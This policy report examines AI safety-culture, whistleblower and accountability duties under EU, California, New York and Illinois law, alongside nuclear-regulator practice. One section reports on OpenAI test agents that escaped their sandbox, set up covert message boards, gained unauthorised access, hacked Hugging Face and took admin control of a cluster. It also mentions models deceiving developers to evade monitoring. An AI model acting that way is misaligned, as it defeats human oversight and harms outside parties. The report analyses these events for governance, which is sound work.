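# Safety culture, whistleblower protection and named accountability as legal duties for AI developers

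## What are the three duties, and which AI developers could they bind?

Governments impose three legal duties on organisations whose mistakes can do great harm: safety culture, whistleblower protection and named accountability. Versions of these duties exist in nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil and banking. Since 2025 the European Union and three American states have begun to write parts of them into law on artificial intelligence (AI). These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more computing power than a threshold each law sets.

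A safety-culture duty requires a company to maintain the shared priorities, habits and unwritten rules that determine how much weight it gives to safety. Suppose a team at an AI company is testing a new model a week before launch and finds that it gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen in one trial out of forty. In a company with a good safety culture, the team asks for more time and gets it, and nobody on the team is penalized for the delay at the next salary review.

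Whistleblower protection forbids employers from retaliating against workers who report wrongdoing or danger they learned about through their work. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and the loss of company shares. If the company launches the model anyway and publishes a risk summary that leaves out the failed trial, a team member may report the result to the state's attorney general, and the company may not fire her for it.

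A duty of named accountability requires the company to tell a regulator which senior person, called the accountable executive, answers for its safety arrangements. When the regulator asks who approved the launch with the pathogen result unresolved, the company must name a person, not just "the launch committee."

### Where "safety culture" came from

The term "safety culture" dates from the Chernobyl accident. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Soviet plant ran an electrical test on its fourth reactor with several safety systems switched off, and the reactor exploded. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting in Vienna that summer, and its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group used the term in the report that followed. The report put most of the blame on operators who had broken the rules.

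The group revised its view in a second report in 1992, finding the safety culture deficient among the Soviet designers and regulators as well as in the control room. The reactor's design made it unstable at low power. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had shown in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it, and nobody had corrected the fault by 1986.

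In a 1991 report, the group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. It divided this into the framework that managers set up and the attitude of the staff who work within it. The division is awkward for lawmakers, who can order a company to open a reporting line but cannot order anyone to believe that using it is worth the trouble. The group argued that attitudes, though intangible, have tangible effects that an inspector can look for.

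People often confuse safety culture with safety climate and safety management systems, which are easier to inspect. Safety climate is what staff say about safety in their workplace at one moment, usually in a survey. It can drop within a week, for instance after layoffs, while the underlying habits may take years to change. A safety management system is a documented set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them, checking the controls and assigning responsibility. A company can have detailed procedures and still employ people who routinely skip some of them. A regulator trying to check culture may well end up checking survey results or written procedures instead, because those are what it can ask to see.

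### What insiders know and regulators do not

Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know about an unreleased model. The California legislature came close to admitting this in the opening findings of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. It noted that companies study the effects of their technology internally, and it described whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the findings in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

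The rest of SB 53 lets a developer keep some safety problems inside the company. If an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system) but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer has no duty to report the theft to the state's Office of Emergency Services, because unauthorised access is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the statute excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out, which is where a test team would expect to see it first.

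So the state may never learn about near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, though the employees who dealt with them know about them.

Release pressure is even harder to see from outside. SB 53 requires developers to publish details of each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The largest companies must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. None of the required disclosures would reveal that a company had cut testing from six weeks to two, or that a manager had asked for the results to be worded more gently. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

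The gap is narrower in Europe. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, last updated its summary of the frontier AI laws in July 2026. According to that summary, developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, and must send the European AI Office a safety report before they put a high-risk model on the market. This is much more than California receives, but the developer still writes the report. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, but on METR's reading the auditor will check whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether the models are safe.

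Insiders can still be mistaken or biased. An engineer may see an alarming result but not the checks that explained it, and a disgruntled employee may have other motives for reporting. Many staff also own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. A regulator can use an insider's report to decide where to look, but it needs the skill to judge what it finds.

### Four ways to write the same duty

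Lawmakers who want staff to be able to raise safety concerns must choose among four kinds of duty, which differ in what an inspector can check and how a company can evade them.

SB 53, for example, has a detailed rule on telling staff about their right to report dangers. The developer must either display a notice in the workplace at all times, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send staff a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. An inspector can verify compliance in an afternoon. But a company can comply fully while its staff remain afraid to report dangers because they remember what happened to the last person who complained. Detailed rules also go out of date. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and that mandated transparency is therefore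 the right place to start. His argument is strong for rules about how to test a model but much weaker for a rule about notices, since the right to report a danger does not change with each new generation of models.

A rule can require an outcome and leave the method to the company: "No worker who has evidence of a serious danger shall be kept from taking it to someone who can act on it, or suffer for having done so." SB 53's ban on retaliation works roughly this way. Compliance is hard to measure, because a breach comes to light only when a worker has already suffered and is willing to say so. Counting reports does not help much, because a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to speak. A regulator could demand a minimum score in a staff survey, but then it would be regulating safety climate, and managers would soon learn how to raise the score.

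A duty can also require a management process: "The company must write a procedure for receiving and investigating concerns, follow it, review it every year and show the regulator the records." Scholars call this management-based regulation. The company plans and manages its own risks, and the regulator inspects how it does so. Statutes often mix this form with others. SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports and leaves most of the design to them, but it also sets some detailed rules: the person who reported must get a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except where a report accuses one of them.

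The same law applies management-based regulation on a larger scale by requiring a "frontier AI framework". Each large developer must write and publish a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including its internal governance practices, and must then comply with it. The argument for this approach is that the company has knowledge of its models that the state lacks. The obvious weakness is that the company sets its own standards, so a developer can make compliance easy by committing to little. The penalty is also modest, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million and far less for the biggest companies.

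The last form is a policy statement that a company can ignore without legal penalty, such as "The state expects AI developers to encourage their staff to raise safety concerns." Two passages of SB 53 take this form, though they deal with other matters. They say developers are "encouraged, but not required" to publish more than the minimum about their models and to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold. Such a statement may still have some effect if officials quote it in their letters or a later legislature turns it into a rule, but that depends on people outside the company caring about it.

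### Which developers the AI laws cover

The four most relevant laws all treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough proxy for how dangerous it might be. They measure computation in arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications.

| Law | Developers covered | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions above and below that line | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
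| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one and has no revenue test. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in both the EU and California has duties under the AI Act but none under SB 53. Article 51 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". It also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can exempt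 a model above the threshold. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes a commitment to promote a healthy "risk culture". That chapter matters only for the few providers whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

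Signing the Code is voluntary but has a legal advantage. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, are still bound by the Act and must prove their compliance by other adequate means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) cites Commission guidelines under which non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

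New York and Illinois copied California's two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory would therefore count as large if its parent company had enough revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but hardly any sales would stay in the lower tier, where it must respect the whistleblower protections but need not publish a framework. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

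New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a company need not have its headquarters there (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The Illinois law's whistleblower provisions take effect a year before its framework and audit requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

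Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since the big developers will operate in all three states. Wiley, writing before Illinois acted, described New York's law as another unique state standard. Davis Wright Tremaine is right about who is covered, because the thresholds are the same. But the laws differ in what covered companies must do, which is Wiley's point. New York gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

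Congress could still change this arrangement. As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. Attempts to override them had come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but that list does not include whistleblower protection.

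One of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws. Politico reported that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She published an outline on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

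## What have AI companies done of their own accord, and how has it held up?

Before any of these laws took effect, the large AI companies had published safety frameworks, opened reporting lines for staff and formed safety committees. Some of these arrangements date from 2024, when OpenAI had a dispute with departing employees over what they could say about the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

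Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that, by May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI. The company had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team meant to make smarter-than-human AI safe, resigned that month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, but Leike complained that the team was struggling to get enough. The company closed the team the same week he resigned.

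Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned by working there.

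The sums at stake are large. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, cites self-reported pay data from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. The median engineer there earns about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. At that rate, an engineer with three years' vested equity would have roughly $735,000 to $950,000 to lose, before counting any rise in the company's value.

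OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and should not have had such a clause. OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out, and the ban on mentioning the agreement made it hard for staff to compare their experiences of it.

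In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They made four requests of AI companies:

- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks.
- Give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
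- Let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

A company can meet the first request by changing its contracts, but the last is much harder to grant because it would let employees decide when the other routes had failed.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive government whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports, whatever an employee has signed. OpenAI replied that its policy protected staff who made legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticizing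 the company from its exit terms.

### Reporting lines and safety committees

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, including a hotline for anonymous reports. Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same month. The revised version let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promised not to use bans on criticism to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

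The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch directs, was still running a campaign called "Publish Your Policies" in July 2026. An unpublished policy may be good, but a job applicant cannot compare it with a rival's, and a journalist cannot easily tell whether the company has broken it.

Ganz and Koch would go further than California's rule on anonymous reports. They want the reporting channel to be independent of executives and the legal department, ideally under the board's control, and staff to be able to report directly to the board. This seems right, because a company's lawyers work to protect the company, and an executive who has set a launch date is badly placed to judge a complaint about it.

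OpenAI also has committees that review safety decisions. In 2025 it put all its safety governance under an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson said the rotation was meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But whoever chaired the group when it approved a model may have left that role by the time something goes wrong. OpenAI also reassigned the first head of its catastrophic risk team in July 2024, and his successor had left the post by the following spring. The company announced neither change publicly.

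### What the published frameworks promise

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

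The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, board oversight and risk culture. The study and the EU Code both use "risk culture" to mean how staff and leaders treat risk. The median governance score was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, compared with only 39% if it had done the same for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. If so, most developers could have improved their governance a good deal without waiting for scientific advances.

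Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, which earned it 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight got zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Under such a framework, the company with the pathogen result in the earlier example could either delay its launch or go ahead without breaking its promises.

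These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria come from a risk management scheme that co-author Siméon Campos had proposed earlier, so a company that manages risk differently loses marks. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing what companies have promised than for judging how safe they are.

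Companies can also withdraw their promises. The study found that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. In February 2026, two months after the study appeared, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the condition makes Anthropic's caution depend on how fast its rivals are moving. If every developer adopted it, none would stop in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could lower their standards together.

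### Who knew about the escaped agents, and who could stop them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts that another team found more evidence on 27 June when it followed up an automated security alert. The agents' activity then caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. But the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand how much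 the agents were communicating. The security team closed some holes, the company rebuilt the damaged system, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone suppressed the warning. The people who saw the message board in May may not have realised how much it mattered, and the people in charge in July had not heard about it. Whistleblower protection would probably have made little difference, because a whistleblower must first recognise a danger and see that the company is failing to deal with it. OpenAI needed a rule requiring staff to report strange observations to someone with the authority to stop the tests.

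Workload may have made matters worse. People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises their account and an anonymous employee's remark to TIME that models had broken out of test environments before. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

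OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because a worried engineer no longer has to prove there is a danger before work stops. But the post does not name the person who approved the restart in July.

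The company also took some expensive steps, pausing reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for the latest models it planned to release and moving staff to security, safety and alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended). Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. On 27 August, Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for failing to respond to OpenAI's pause despite its own security incidents. Four days later, in a post called "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

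OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, criticized OpenAI's technical report for showing little self-reflection about decision making and safety culture.

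### Six days for the outside reviewers

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend six days in its offices studying more than a thousand very long transcripts and over a million message board entries. They wrote up the work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not read everything, so they used AI models to help, including one that had taken part in the incident. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

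OpenAI also decided which period they could examine. Jackson and Ford say it ran from 26 June to 13 July, while The Indian Express describes it as the week of the attack. Either way, it excluded late May, when an OpenAI team first noticed the message board, so the public account of who knew what in May comes largely from OpenAI. It also excluded the days after 13 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks this part of the incident probably matters more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the problem was and whether OpenAI is fixing it.

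No law required OpenAI to invite the reviewers, and it supported the publication of an embarrassing report. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. But the reviewers depend on such invitations, and they wrote in their report that their work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", which gives them a reason to be tactful. METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with access to the models and the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this case the reviewers never got access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

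### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", and that it gave this reason only verbally and without details. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni understood OpenAI to be accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives all three accounts.

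OpenAI disputed this version on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their public letter. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement.

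An outsider cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could give the same reason. OpenAI investigated the matter, decided it and kept the evidence private. The researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee only after they had lost their jobs. Their former colleagues must now decide how freely to talk to METR, and they will probably be more careful whether or not the dismissals were fair.

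A month earlier, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity there would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Giving up that equity made him more credible, though he still owned equity in OpenAI from his previous job.

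Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." An internal hotline is of little use for a complaint like this, because he reported no breach and objected to the company's whole strategy, which its leaders had chosen openly.

Anthropic's response was unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more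 than he disagreed.

This is very different from OpenAI's lifetime ban on criticism, and it suggests that people at Anthropic can say alarming things in public. But it also shows the limits of letting people speak freely. As Stanciuc points out, the people involved all appear to believe the risk is real, but none of them thinks they can stop alone.

### Is voluntary practice enough?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that pressure from staff, journalists and experts has a remarkable record of changing what AI companies do. He says many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear losing talent. Public pressure can also work faster than legislation. OpenAI abandoned the exit agreements within days of the Vox story, which supports his view. He also discusses a draft federal bill, privately circulated by Anthropic, that would have barred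 states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. After heavy criticism online, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law, though Wiblin thinks the changes it has mentioned are too small.

But the public can only object to problems it knows about, and both of these cases began with documents that a company had not meant to publish. This kind of pressure will weaken if staff become afraid to talk to outsiders. It also tends to come late. OpenAI paused its training after its agents had attacked another company, and the observations made in May did not reach the people running the response in July.

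The companies no longer claim that voluntary practice is enough. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A single national law might well suit a company that would otherwise face several state laws, but OpenAI can't easily call for mandatory rules while maintaining that voluntary ones work.

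*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and the events of 2026 suggest that verification matters most where a company has an obvious interest in the outcome. OpenAI may be better placed than any legislature to write the rules on which alert goes to which engineer. But voluntary practice is not enough on other matters, because OpenAI should not be the only judge of whether it fired someone unfairly, or decide which weeks of an incident outsiders may examine.

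## How do regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and offshore oil require a safety culture?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, asks their owners to maintain a good safety culture, but only in a policy statement that it cannot enforce. No American rule requires one. NRC inspectors still look for signs of a bad culture, using a method that grew out of a near-accident in 2002 and that the agency cut back in 2026. The American regulators of aviation and offshore oil also write binding rules about procedures and address most of safety culture through guidance.

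### A statement the NRC cannot enforce

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists nine traits of a good safety culture. In such a culture, leaders show their commitment to safety in their decisions, and staff identify problems promptly and fix them according to their importance. People feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and they keep a "questioning attitude" by avoiding complacency and continually challenging existing conditions. The other traits concern personal accountability, work processes, learning, communication and respect.

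The statement covers everyone the NRC regulates, including hospitals that use radioactive materials and suppliers of safety-related parts. Some commenters on the draft asked how the NRC would enforce it. The Commission answered that policy statements express its expectations and do not bind anyone. It kept open the option of writing a rule but thought a statement was a better way to engage the industry. It also said that it had not developed the traits for inspections and that the NRC "will not monitor or trend values", which each organisation must do for itself. The NRC can still monitor performance and treat poor performance as a possible sign of a cultural problem.

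Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, correctly noted that the NRC's statement did not require a good safety culture, and mocked the agency for announcing how "swell" one would be. But by then, NRC inspectors had been recording cultural causes in their reports for eight years.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and corroded through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. For years, staff had cleaned up acid deposits and replaced filters clogged with rust without tracing where the rust came from.

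Investigators concluded that weaknesses in safety culture were the root cause. The NRC had missed them too. According to its *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023), an NRC task force found that the agency's guidance on checking whether staff could raise concerns had not revealed the plant's problems. In 2005 the agency fined the plant's operator $5.45 million, mostly for running the reactor with a leak, but it had no rule allowing it to fine the company for its culture.

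In 2004, NRC staff proposed several remedies, including a regulation on safety culture and a routine inspection of it. The commissioners rejected both and told the staff to cover safety culture in the inspections they already did. They also ruled out surveys of plant workers and asked for tools that would let inspectors rely on more objective findings. The agency had reason to be cautious, because until 2000 it had rated plants under a system with a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, and an overall grade for culture would have drawn the same complaint.

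### How inspectors record a cultural cause

The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every operating plant. Suppose one of them discovers that a maintenance crew skipped a step in the instructions and so left a backup pump set up wrongly. She writes a finding and rates its risk on a scale from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red (high). Then she tags the finding with the cause that contributed most to it, here a failure to follow procedures.

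Until 2026, NRC inspectors could choose from 23 tags to label a finding's cause. Fourteen concerned human performance, six concerned how the plant finds and fixes problems, and three concerned whether staff feel free to speak up. The NRC calls these areas "cross-cutting" because they affect every part of a plant. Inspectors have tagged about 80% of Green findings each year since 2007, but they have hardly ever used the tags on speaking up, which appear on only three findings in the NRC's 2023 review. Inspectors rarely trace a fault such as a misaligned pump to fear of reporting, and the NRC usually learns of that fear when a worker complains. Freedom to speak up is also the only part of safety culture backed by a binding rule, which bans discrimination against nuclear workers who raise safety concerns.

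The company must run a corrective action programme, in which staff log problems and managers track the repairs. The inspectors sample the entries. None of this requires the company to produce a document about its culture.

A single tag has no consequences. From 2006 to 2015, the NRC could declare a "substantive cross-cutting issue" after four findings with the same tag within a year, to tell the company that it was worried. A review in 2014 found no correlation between these declarations and plants' performance ratings, and some companies took no meaningful action after receiving several. The NRC then raised the threshold to six findings with the same tag in each of three consecutive assessment periods, or a larger total across a whole area.

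The NRC made only two declarations in the following decade, according to its *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). The old threshold of four findings would have flagged 89 patterns in the same period, though half of them lasted for only one assessment. The paper concludes that companies were correcting themselves before the agency had to step in, but some inspectors thought the new thresholds were too high. The inspectors have a point. The number of Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, largely because the NRC changed how it screened them. With fewer findings to tag, a plant could stay under the threshold without improving its culture.

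The tags give some indication of which plants will move to stricter oversight. In the 2023 review, among plants under the lightest level of oversight, 42% of those with 14 or more human performance tags in a year moved to stricter oversight the next year, compared with 18% of the others. But inspectors tag most findings, so plants with many tags usually have many findings. The comparison therefore does not show that knowing the cultural cause predicts trouble better than counting the findings.

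### When the NRC examines the culture itself

The NRC places each plant in a column according to its inspection findings and performance data, and looks harder at culture as the results get worse. This is how the system worked from late 2015 until January 2026:

| Column | Results that put a plant there | What the NRC did about culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green only | Tagged findings and watched for patterns |
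| 2 | One or two White in the same area | Checked that the company had considered cultural causes |
| 3 | Three White in the same area, or one Yellow | Checked independently for cultural causes, and could run its own evaluation |
| 4 | Several Yellow, or one Red | Carried out its own assessment of the plant's safety culture |

The assessment in Column 4 is the closest the NRC comes to inspecting culture directly. Even there, it tells assessors to judge a plant's values and behaviours by how far its policies, programmes and processes give safety issues the attention they need. Only five plants have had this assessment since 2006. The 2023 review called it highly effective because none of the five later fell back into Column 3 or 4, but this is weak evidence, particularly as two of them, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, closed permanently within a few years.

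The review found the tagging programme less effective before a plant gets into serious trouble. Two companies had open cross-cutting issues in 2008 and entered Column 3. Inspectors agreed with the companies' own analyses of the cultural causes and decided not to run a separate evaluation. Both plants were back in Column 3 by 2010, and by 2011 one was in Column 4 and the other was under a special regime for plants shut down over serious performance problems. In another case, the NRC used every option the programme gave it, and the company still failed to make lasting improvements. Under the programme, the NRC can express concern about a company's culture, but it can compel the company to act only when it finds a breach of some other rule.

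### What the NRC cut in 2026

Congress and the White House have since pushed the NRC to inspect more efficiently. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, meant to speed up nuclear development, required the agency to review its inspection programmes, and a May 2025 executive order directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactor owners.

NRC staff considered abolishing the cultural tags, as some outsiders wanted, but advised against it because the tags were the only part of reactor oversight that tracked safety culture. They proposed replacing the 23 tags with three, one for each area, so that inspectors and companies would spend less time arguing over which tag to use. The commissioners agreed on 26 January 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They also asked the staff to reconsider the thresholds. The drawback of the broader tags is that a company learns less from "human performance" than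 from a tag specifying that its staff do not follow procedures. In late August the contents page of the inspection manual still listed the 2019 chapter on the old tags, so inspectors may not yet have received new instructions.

A second change in the same decision may matter more. A plant can now receive any number of White results and stay in Column 2. The staff acknowledged that such a plant would miss the independent check for cultural causes that comes with Column 3, and suggested that the NRC could send a separate inspection. The 2023 reviewers had instead recommended letting the NRC evaluate culture at Column 2 plants, because they thought several White results might well have a common cultural cause.

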